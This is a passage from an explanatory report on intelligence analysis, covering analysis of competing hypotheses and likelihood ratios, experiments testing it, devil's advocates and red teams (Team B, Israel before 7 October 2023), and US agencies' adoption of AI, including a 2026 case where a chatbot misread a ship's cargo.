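### Diagnosticity

Steps 3 and 4 depend on diagnosticity, which is how well an item of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer gives the example of a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but can infer little about the illness, because many illnesses cause fever.

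The likelihood ratio expresses diagnosticity as a number. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis A) / P(evidence | hypothesis B)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless for choosing between the two. A ratio of 10 means that it favours A strongly, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it favours B just as strongly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives the effect on the analyst's belief:

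posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more likely A seemed than B before the evidence arrived, and the posterior odds are how much more likely A should seem afterwards. ACH has no step for prior odds. Heuer suggested that analysts could put probabilities in the matrix instead of pluses and minuses, but he treated this as optional.

### The aluminium tubes as a matrix

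The dispute over Iraq's tubes shows how much the choice of method can matter. In the matrix below, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. The marks for tolerances and price follow the CIA's reading in 2002. The percentages are guesses for illustration, not estimates anyone made at the time.

| Evidence | Rotors | Rockets | Chance if for rotors | Chance if for rockets | Ratio, rockets to rotors |
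|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alloy, diameter and wall thickness match Iraq's existing rocket | I | C | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Iraq wants enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges | I | C | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| The tolerances seem too strict for a cheap rocket | C | I | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| The price seems high | C | I | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | C | C | 90% | 90% | 1 |
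| **Total** | **2 I** | **2 I** | | | **12** |

The two hypotheses tie on ACH's count, but multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 10 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 12, so the same evidence favours rockets by 12 to 1. The results differ because the count gives the close match with an existing rocket no more weight than the price. An analyst who initially thought rotors four times as likely as rockets should have ended up favouring rockets by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Only an analyst who started with odds of more than 12 to 1 for rotors should still have favoured them.

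The count is also too sensitive to small changes. Suppose the analyst adds the disputed report that Saddam Hussein was personally interested in the tubes and marks it as inconsistent with rockets. Rockets now have three marks against them and rotors have two, so the count favours rotors. If that report favours rotors by only 1.5 to 1, the combined ratio falls from 12 to 8 and still clearly favours rockets.

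Heuer called the count of inconsistent evidence a rough ranking and used a double minus for especially strong evidence. Many later versions of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) score each item from −2 to +2 and add up only the negative scores. But analysts have no common rule for when an item deserves −2, so they can read the evidence the same way and still reach different answers. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against B. They all give A −5. An analyst who uses −2 freely gives B −6 and prefers A. One who avoids −2 gives B −3 and prefers B. One who uses it for two of the three items gives B −5 and has a tie.

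Counting only the evidence against a hypothesis is harder to defend. Heuer borrowed the idea from science, where a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Evidence in intelligence work is seldom that conclusive. A strict tolerance makes the rocket hypothesis less likely without ruling it out, and evidence that strongly favours a hypothesis should count as well. The count also misses weak evidence that accumulates, such as a series of empty searches for a hidden factory. Each empty search is consistent with the factory existing or not existing, so an analyst would probably delete it in step 4, even though many together should make the factory seem less likely.

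Likelihood ratios have a weakness too, since someone has to supply the percentages. They also can't make up for a missing fact. The Army's rocket specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, so they could not have filled in the first row. Without that row, the combined ratio drops to 1.2, which hardly favours either side, and ACH's count favours rotors.

### Two reports from one source

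Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. In the tubes matrix they are not quite independent, because strict tolerances tend to raise the price. The problem is much worse when several reports come from the same person.

Suppose two reports each favour the existence of a mobile weapons factory by 4 to 1. If they come from sources who made their observations separately, together they favour it by 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and an analyst who started at even odds should think the factory is 94% likely to exist. But if the second report only repeats what the first source said, it adds nothing, and the analyst should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

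An analyst using ACH can make the same mistake by giving each report its own row, so that two reports from one informant count twice against the rival hypothesis. To avoid this, analysts have to know which reports share a source, and in Curveball's time they often could not tell.

### What happened when researchers tested ACH

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal methods in a paper published in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he found ACH offered a significant advantage. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, described his results as mixed because the method helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

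Cheikes and colleagues ran their own experiment, which they republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as lead author. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants judged why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa exploded in 1989. The possible causes were powder rammed in too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage by a crew member. The participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The researchers arranged the items so that the early ones favoured ramming and sabotage, while the full set favoured static electricity. Twelve people, chosen at random, took a short tutorial in ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve just read the evidence and rated it at the end.

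The researchers then checked whether people who believed an explanation more strongly gave more weight to later evidence for it. Among participants who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a large reduction in bias. Among former analysts, it was already low without ACH, at 0.18, and was 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each group had only five or seven people, so even the favourable result is uncertain. ACH also did not make people significantly more willing to abandon their first choice.

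Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested 50 British analysts who had worked for 14 months on average. They randomly assigned half to take half a day of ACH training and use the method. The other half had no ACH training and could work as they liked. All the analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, as the researchers assumed, Bayes' theorem gives the most probable tribe a probability of 46%.

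| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
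| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The totals are smaller where the researchers could not assess everyone's work. The ACH group did more of what Heuer wanted but was no better at finding the correct answer. Neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most of the rest weighed both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which is arguably more sensible.

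The same analysts also gave a probability for each tribe, and the research team published those results separately in 2018. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% in the comparison group and 177% in the ACH group. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Both differences favoured the comparison group, but neither was statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that ACH does harm. ACH users were much better at rating which traits were useful for identifying the man. But those who rated the traits well were no more accurate about the tribe, perhaps because the method gave them only a crude way to combine what they had noticed.

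Martha Whitesmith tested ACH in a 2016 experiment, described in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), with a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. The participants were seven British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London. Using the version of ACH taught to Britain's intelligence agencies did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which the evidence arrived. But with so few participants, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. The possibility of deception had the most influence on how credible participants found the information, much as it did with the analysts who assessed the original intelligence.

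Later trials had more participants but few or no working analysts. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 people to judge six cases in which both the sources and their information varied in reliability. The ACH group's probabilities were no more coherent than the comparison group's. Maegherman and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case and let them choose what further evidence to collect. The ACH group and the comparison group both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the matrix.

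Even the matrix layout Heuer recommended, with hypotheses as columns, may be a mistake. In another experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university compared two hypotheses using information that was already scored for them. Those who saw the hypotheses as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them as columns. In a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets by the same researchers, about two thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. ACH may therefore address a problem that many analysts don't have, at least in exercises where they have no stake in the answer.

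A review of seven papers on ACH concluded that no study had shown an overall benefit for intelligence analysis, according to passages on Hypothesis (2024), a website where readers annotate documents. One reader there suggests that a generation of analysts may already have learned to avoid confirmation bias from Heuer's writing, leaving little for formal training to improve. That could explain the low bias among the former analysts in the USS Iowa experiment, but so could other factors, such as the kind of person who becomes an analyst.

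### What helped more

The British tribe experiment also tested two simple corrections that anyone can make after the analysts have finished. One is to adjust each analyst's probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If an analyst gives four exclusive possibilities 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100% with the least possible change. This method reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced it to 13.

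The other correction is to average several people's answers. When the researchers made all 50 analysts' probabilities coherent and then averaged them, the error fell to 9 points. Most of the improvement came from averaging two or three people's answers, so an agency would not need 50 analysts on every question.

These gains are less impressive when compared with simple guesses. Someone with no information who gave every tribe 25% would have missed by an average of 13.5 points, so making the probabilities coherent mostly corrected an arithmetic error. Someone who gave each tribe its share of the population would have missed by 9.5 points, about the same as the averaged group. But averaging also steadily improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, beyond pulling the numbers toward the middle, and it did not do this for randomly generated answers.

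Averaging the analysts' judgments would not have fixed the Iraq estimate, because averaging can't remove a mistake that all the analysts share. Adjusting their probabilities to add up to 100% would not have fixed it either, because probabilities that add up can still be wrong.

Other researchers have tried to change how people think before they reach a judgment. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which one session of a training video game reduced confirmation bias for at least two months. They also recommend teaching Bayesian reasoning, which would at least make analysts consider prior odds. They acknowledge that it can be complex and may require software.

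### Were the tests fair to ACH?

Defenders of the method can argue that half a day's training and a short exercise poorly represent months of work on a real problem. The tribe experiment also gave both groups all the hypotheses and evidence, and assured them that the prisoner had told the truth. The ACH group therefore had little to gain from step 1 and no unreliable source to discover in step 6. The comparison group was also told to consider every hypothesis, identify the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, so the experiment partly compared ACH with a less structured version of the same method.

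Dhami and colleagues answer that real problems are harder, so a method that fails on a tidy exercise is unlikely to do better with ambiguous and deceptive evidence. That is a fair reply about the scoring rule, but it is less convincing about the search for hypotheses and the rechecking of sources, which are the parts of ACH most relevant to Iraq and which the tribe experiment hardly tested. Their stronger reply is that agencies give only brief training and their analysts skip steps, so if ACH works only when experts follow it exactly, the agencies are not getting its benefits. British defence intelligence also published its own version, in which analysts add up how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis instead of counting inconsistencies.

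Heuer did not guarantee correct answers. He wrote that the analyst must make the decision, "not the matrix", and claimed that the method leaves an audit trail, so that people who disagree can find the exact point of difference. This would have helped in the argument over the tubes, where a row for the dimensions of Iraq's rocket would have forced the Army's specialists to fill it in or admit that they didn't know. Heuer expected groups to benefit most, but this is largely untested. Dhami and colleagues describe one study of nine student groups that all used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all of them and was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs.

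An audit trail is valuable only if it records how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their final matrix. A supervisor reviewing those matrices would have been checking reasoning that the analysts had not followed.

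## Do devil's advocates and red teams change conclusions?

Analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses to challenge their own conclusions, but an agency can also assign other people to challenge them. Intelligence services call such a person a "devil's advocate", a term borrowed from the Roman Catholic Church, which for centuries appointed someone to argue against proposed saints. US agencies had devil's advocates and red teams available in 2002, but the Senate committee found in its 2004 report that they had not used them to test the belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The only challenge in the estimate came from agencies that sincerely disagreed with the majority.

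### Four ways to organise disagreement

| Form | What the challengers do | When they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned devil's advocate | Attack the assumptions behind a judgment and build a case for another one, whatever they personally believe | Once analysts have a draft or a settled view |
| Sincere dissenter | Argue for a judgment they actually hold, in a meeting, a footnote or a separate memo | While colleagues or agencies negotiate the text |
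| Red team playing the adversary | Reason from the adversary's aims, values and information about what it would do | Before or during drafting |
| Competing team | Study the same evidence separately and write a rival assessment | In parallel with the main team, before the two compare results |

The descriptions of devil's advocacy and red teaming are based on *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study of Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

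In 2002 a devil's advocate could have challenged the draft judgment on chemical weapons by arguing that the tanker trucks were carrying water. A red team would have put itself in Saddam Hussein's position and asked why a ruler who had destroyed his weapons might hide that fact. A competing team would have worked from the satellite images, the tube specifications and Curveball's reports without seeing the draft.

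Each method can miss something. A devil's advocate who works only from the draft may never learn about evidence that the drafters overlooked. A red team's value depends on how well it understands the adversary. A competing team requires the most resources, and both teams will probably believe a source who is lying.

### Experiments on dissent

In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy. In a typical experiment, everyone receives an expert's recommendation and some people also receive a critique of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

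The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups a third person argued for a high sum, using the same arguments whether presenting them as a sincere opinion or playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and recorded whether they were the participant's own or repeated what others had said. Participants who faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view.

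They might have done so because they didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion was unknown. It also measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Nemeth said in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a person cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

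These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. Sincere dissent is harder to arrange than a devil's advocate, since an agency can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. It can only avoid punishing people who do, or choose reviewers who already doubt the judgment. Nemeth's experiments are also weak evidence about accuracy, because a compensation case has no correct answer.

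A later experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each member of a team a clue that nobody else had. The team could find the best option only by combining the clues. Teams that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but they also had more personal conflict. The American agencies faced a similar problem with the aluminium tubes, since the Energy Department knew the dimensions of Iraq's rocket and the Army's rocket specialists did not. In the experiment, though, everyone with a clue was in the same discussion.

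The laboratory evidence for devil's advocacy is better than the evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but mostly comes from short exercises with people who had little at stake. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, noted that structured techniques had received little systematic evaluation. Researchers have had to rely on a few well-documented cases for evidence on real assessments.

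### Team B and the Red Cell

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that National Intelligence Estimates understated the Soviet Union's strategic weapons. It proposed that other experts examine the same intelligence. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) is still the main official inquiry into the experiment.

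The board helped choose three "B Teams". Two examined technical questions, and one, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. The "A Team" was the agencies' own analysts, who were already working on that year's estimate. According to a CIA memorandum, the two sides wrote first drafts, met to criticise each other's work and revised their drafts as they saw fit. Both then presented their views to the agency heads, who then considered the estimate. The B Team also wrote comments on the estimate, and the A Team prepared a reply to the B Team's report.

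The committee found that the B Team exercise worked well on the technical questions, where the two sides learned from each other. On Soviet objectives it found little exchange between them. The organisers had chosen people from only one part of the range of opinion, so the committee considered the outcome "predetermined". Pipes's team spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the new one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked a one-sided account to the press. The committee rejected a newspaper claim that the B Team had turned the estimate around "180 degrees".

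Three senators on the committee added separate views. Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to judge which side was right, and argued that nobody can assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate.

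Wallop's test did not favour the B Team in the long run. The B Team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the Soviets deployed only 235. The B Team also found no evidence of a new submarine technology but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed it undetected. Analysts later made the same mistake about Iraq's mobile factories. In 1989 a CIA review concluded that the agencies had substantially overestimated the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986, including when the B Team called their estimates complacent.

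Wallop had a point about the preceding decade, when the agencies repeatedly predicted that the Soviets would build fewer missiles than they did. But the B Team may have been correcting an error that the agencies had stopped making. Its admirers still value its criticism of the agencies' methods. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the team's report and argues that some of the habits the team identified, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation, persist.

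The CIA's Red Cell works on a much smaller scale. George Tenet set it up just after 11 September 2001 to give senior officials ideas that ordinary analysts were not giving them. Its members write short, openly speculative papers. In one from 2010, which WikiLeaks published, they considered what might happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. These papers are separate from the agency's regular assessments, so analysts don't have to revise anything in response. There is little public evidence on whether the Red Cell has changed the agency's judgments. It existed in 2002, but the agencies still did not challenge their main assumption about Iraq.

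### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack that its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had considered unlikely. After an inquiry led by the judge Shimon Agranat, Aman created a unit to challenge its own assessments, called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely". Colby proposed a devil's advocate for the American agencies after the same war, but nothing came of it, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, a CIA history.

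Yosef Kuperwasser, who led Aman's research division until 2006, describes how the Israeli unit was supposed to work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers against the division's conclusions and sent them directly to the head of Aman and all major decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Separately, any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo criticising his or her own department, but analysts seldom did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments might already have included their views, and says that senior officers did not criticise those who wrote such memos.

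A 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza describes problems with the devil's advocate unit in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, according to *Intelligence Supervision*, a review published by the Israeli research institute INSS. The unit's job is to unsettle people, which damages its relations with the analysts whose information and cooperation it needs. Its staff may then miss discussions and write criticism that overlooks important details. They also struggle to find a clear claim to challenge, because analysts often word their judgments vaguely or combine several arguments. The book finds that the unit has been most effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. The unit therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of the person who runs the organisation it is meant to challenge.

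In September 2023 the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit tried to warn of a confrontation with Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted calm, but he expected it to act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at the annual strategic assessment session of Aman, the military intelligence directorate, on the 26th, and repeated his argument the next day at a discussion attended by the head of military intelligence. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes his account from a letter written two months after Hamas's October attack, in which he said both papers had gone to all decision-makers in the military and the political leadership.

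No one appears to have acted on his warnings. Hanauer and Connell found that the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, but they doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders so sure that Hamas was deterred. Other warnings also failed. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Aman and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had each issued two documents warning that war was becoming more likely. Aman also had a captured Hamas plan for a large invasion, called Jericho Wall. A sergeant in Aman's signals intelligence unit saw that Hamas was rehearsing the plan and warned her superiors. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." A commander threatened to court-martial a soldier who watched the border if she kept talking about "nonsense".

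The sergeant and the border observers were sincere dissenters, but sincerity was not enough to change the conclusion. They had detailed evidence but little access to senior leaders. The head of the devil's advocate unit could reach those leaders, but the reasons quoted from his letter concern regional politics, not the captured plan or the drills. A paper that brought the detailed evidence to senior leaders might have been harder to dismiss, although those who thought Hamas incapable of an invasion could still have rejected it.

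Officials also have some reason to discount a devil's advocate, because disagreeing is the job. In an invented example, officials see a 5% chance of an attack in the next month. If a devil's advocate would warn them in 90% of the months before an attack and in 60% of quiet months, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a warning should raise their estimate to about 7%. If an ordinary analyst would warn them in 50% of the months before an attack but in only 5% of quiet months, the ratio is 10, and a warning should raise their estimate to about 34%. This calculation covers only the fact that someone has given a warning. The evidence in a memo deserves the same weight whoever wrote it, but a reader who dismisses the memo because it came from a devil's advocate may not read the evidence.

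Israel's military later investigated itself and found that nobody had discussed what would follow if the prevailing view was wrong, DW reported. This is hard to reconcile with the unit's four warnings, unless the investigators meant that commanders never took up the question. An expert committee that reviewed the military's investigations concluded that there had been no lack of information, according to Israel National News. Aman's own inquiry recommended more diverse opinions and more criticism. Yariv Inbar, an Aman veteran, pointed out in Ynetnews' *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7* that officials had drawn similar conclusions after 1973.

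The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues that Israel had no effective institutional process for questioning assumptions. Israel did have a process for raising questions, and the unit's chief used it, but nothing seems to have required his readers to reply.

### Why the dissents of 2002 had so little effect

The Iraq estimate included objections to its nuclear evidence from the Energy Department and from INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau. INR's main objection appeared in the key judgments, where a busy reader could find it, but its doubts about the uranium story were in an annex. In July 2003 a senior administration official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read the whole document.

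Even a careful reader could have underestimated the dissents. The Energy Department still endorsed the majority's nuclear conclusion, and INR relied on that department's experts for its view of the tubes, so the two agencies offered a single technical opinion. Neither disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A member of Congress could have accepted both dissents in full and still voted for war because of those weapons.

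The dissents also came late, after the CIA had settled on its view of the tubes and the administration had taken a public position. The rules let the majority record an objection without explaining why it thought the Energy Department was wrong about the rocket. If the CIA had been required to answer that point in writing, it would have had to look up the rocket's dimensions.

Officials gave the objections less weight in public. In the unclassified version of the estimate, the CIA wrote that "some" specialists believed the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that these included the government's leading centrifuge experts. Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that the tubes were controversial, but he attributed the rocket explanation to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves".

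Yet INR did change parts of Powell's speech. Its analysts reviewed a draft a few days before and marked 38 claims as weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's drafters removed or altered 28 of them, according to memos published with the Senate committee's 2004 report. INR did not persuade Powell to drop the tubes. It had the same analysts and much the same information as in October, but this time it was commenting on individual sentences for someone who would have to defend them in public under his own name.

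### Conditions for an effective challenge

| Challenge | Access to evidence | Independence | Timing | Did anyone have to answer? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B Teams on technical questions, 1976 | Yes | Outsiders | Before the estimate was final | Yes | Useful changes |
| B Team on Soviet objectives, 1976 | Yes | Outsiders, but chosen for similar views | Before the estimate was final | Yes | Little agreement |
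| Israeli devil's advocate, 2023 | Unclear | Separate unit inside Aman | 10 to 16 days before the attack | No | None apparent |
| INR and Energy dissents, 2002 | Yes, on the tubes | Separate agencies, but INR relied on Energy | After officials had taken a public position | No | Little |
| INR review of Powell's speech, 2003 | Yes | Powell's own bureau | Days before the speech | Yes, on each claim | 28 of 38 disputed claims removed or changed |

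Five cases cannot prove a rule, and other differences may explain the results. For example, the technical B Teams worked on questions that evidence could settle, while nobody could measure Soviet intentions. But the cases suggest why challengers need more than permission to disagree.

Devil's advocates and red teams need the underlying reports, because a critic who has only the finished text can question its logic but can't discover that two reports came from the same source. They also need to be independent of one another and of the people they criticise. Pipes's team was independent of the CIA, but its members shared a view of the Soviet Union and had little reason to test it. A team meant to provide a real test should include people who disagree about the likely answer.

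A challenge also has to arrive while the consumer can still change course. On the morning of 7 October 2023, hours before the invasion, Israel's chief of staff asked Aman to re-examine its information on the assumption that Hamas might want war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request from a senior leader for such an analysis of Gaza. A challenge may also come too late for officials who have publicly committed themselves to a policy, because changing their minds would then hurt them politically.

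The condition that agencies most often neglect is that someone must answer the challenger. Since 2004, US law has required someone to be responsible for alternative analysis, but an agency can comply by producing a paper that nobody uses. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) argues that Israeli commanders share responsibility with intelligence officers for testing the assumptions behind their plans. It quotes Moshe Ya'alon, a former defence minister and head of Aman, who wrote that policymakers become responsible for an assessment when they adopt it. Agencies could require analysts or commanders to write down which of the challenger's points they accept, which they reject and what evidence would change their minds. This would take time, so an agency could reserve it for a few judgments on which a major decision depends. An official could still write a dismissive reply, but later reviewers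 could at least see whether anyone had considered the evidence.

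## How are intelligence agencies using AI to write assessments?

In 2025 the CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, disclosed this in a speech on 9 April 2026, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He also said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. It isn't publicly known what the report was about, who read it or how much of it a person rewrote. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by SCSP, the think tank that hosted the speech, describes the report as "AI-assisted", which could mean the software played a much smaller role.

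US agencies had already been using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for narrower jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that a 2019 DIA project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking used it to summarise evidence. Ellis has broader plans for the CIA, which wants to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software in the coming years. They would sort incoming information, flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

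Ellis said that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but that is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments. Whoever chooses between "has" and "may have", as the drafters did on Iraq's weapons in 2002, does a large part of the analysis, even if someone else approves the sentence.

Other officials have mostly stressed speed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach". At the April event, an intelligence officer from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command argued that failing to adopt AI was riskier than adopting it. The command works with technical experts who can deploy tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, wanted analysts to experiment freely as long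 as policymakers did not see the unrefined results. According to SCSP, he would measure success by scalability and completeness, neither of which measures whether the assessments were right.

The Pentagon is adopting AI at least as fast. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give the department's three million staff access to leading AI models at every classification level. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards.

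### Rules on disclosing AI use

Under Pentagon principles, military AI systems must be traceable, reliable and governable, and staff are responsible for using appropriate judgment. But the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output, according to CNN reporting summarised in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

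No general rule seems to require analysts to tell readers when AI helped write a report. In June 2026 Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the government's National Intelligence University, was still urging the agencies to adopt one. She wanted each report to separate the AI's contributions from the analyst's and to describe the instructions (prompts) the analyst gave the AI. Individual agencies may have stricter, unpublished rules. ICD 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods. That arguably covers a chatbot, but an analyst who thinks of the chatbot as a search engine or a typing aid might not think the requirement applies.

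### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

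Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard form of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

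Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the interception. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), credits officials. If CNN is right, no one caught the mistake while the report was being written and distributed, and it reached the people about to act on it.

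All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and they did not all vouch for the same details.

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two and one other person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |

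The last claim is partly a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding could have led to fighting, but it could also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot confused two similar products or invented a connection. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was going. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Outsiders also do not know how the analyst worded the question or whether a manager approved the report.

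It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, though this may matter less than it seems. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so a secure system could protect secret information and still misread a manifest.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted. According to the same newsletter, a source told CNN that the ship was not an isolated case of hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. One anonymous remark can't establish how common such errors are. To find out, the agencies would need to count them, including those that analysts catch before anyone else sees the draft.

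### Which standards did the report fail?

The report on the ship is not public, and it is unclear whether Special Operations Command held its analyst to ICD 203. But the report appears to have failed several of the directive's nine tradecraft standards.

The clearest failure was on standard 1, which covers sources and methods. The most important method was a chatbot's interpretation of a manifest, but officials apparently learned about it only when they investigated. Readers of the Iraq estimate did not know how much depended on Curveball, but the agencies at least knew he was a person who could be lying. A commander who does not know a chatbot was involved has no reason to ask about its error rate.

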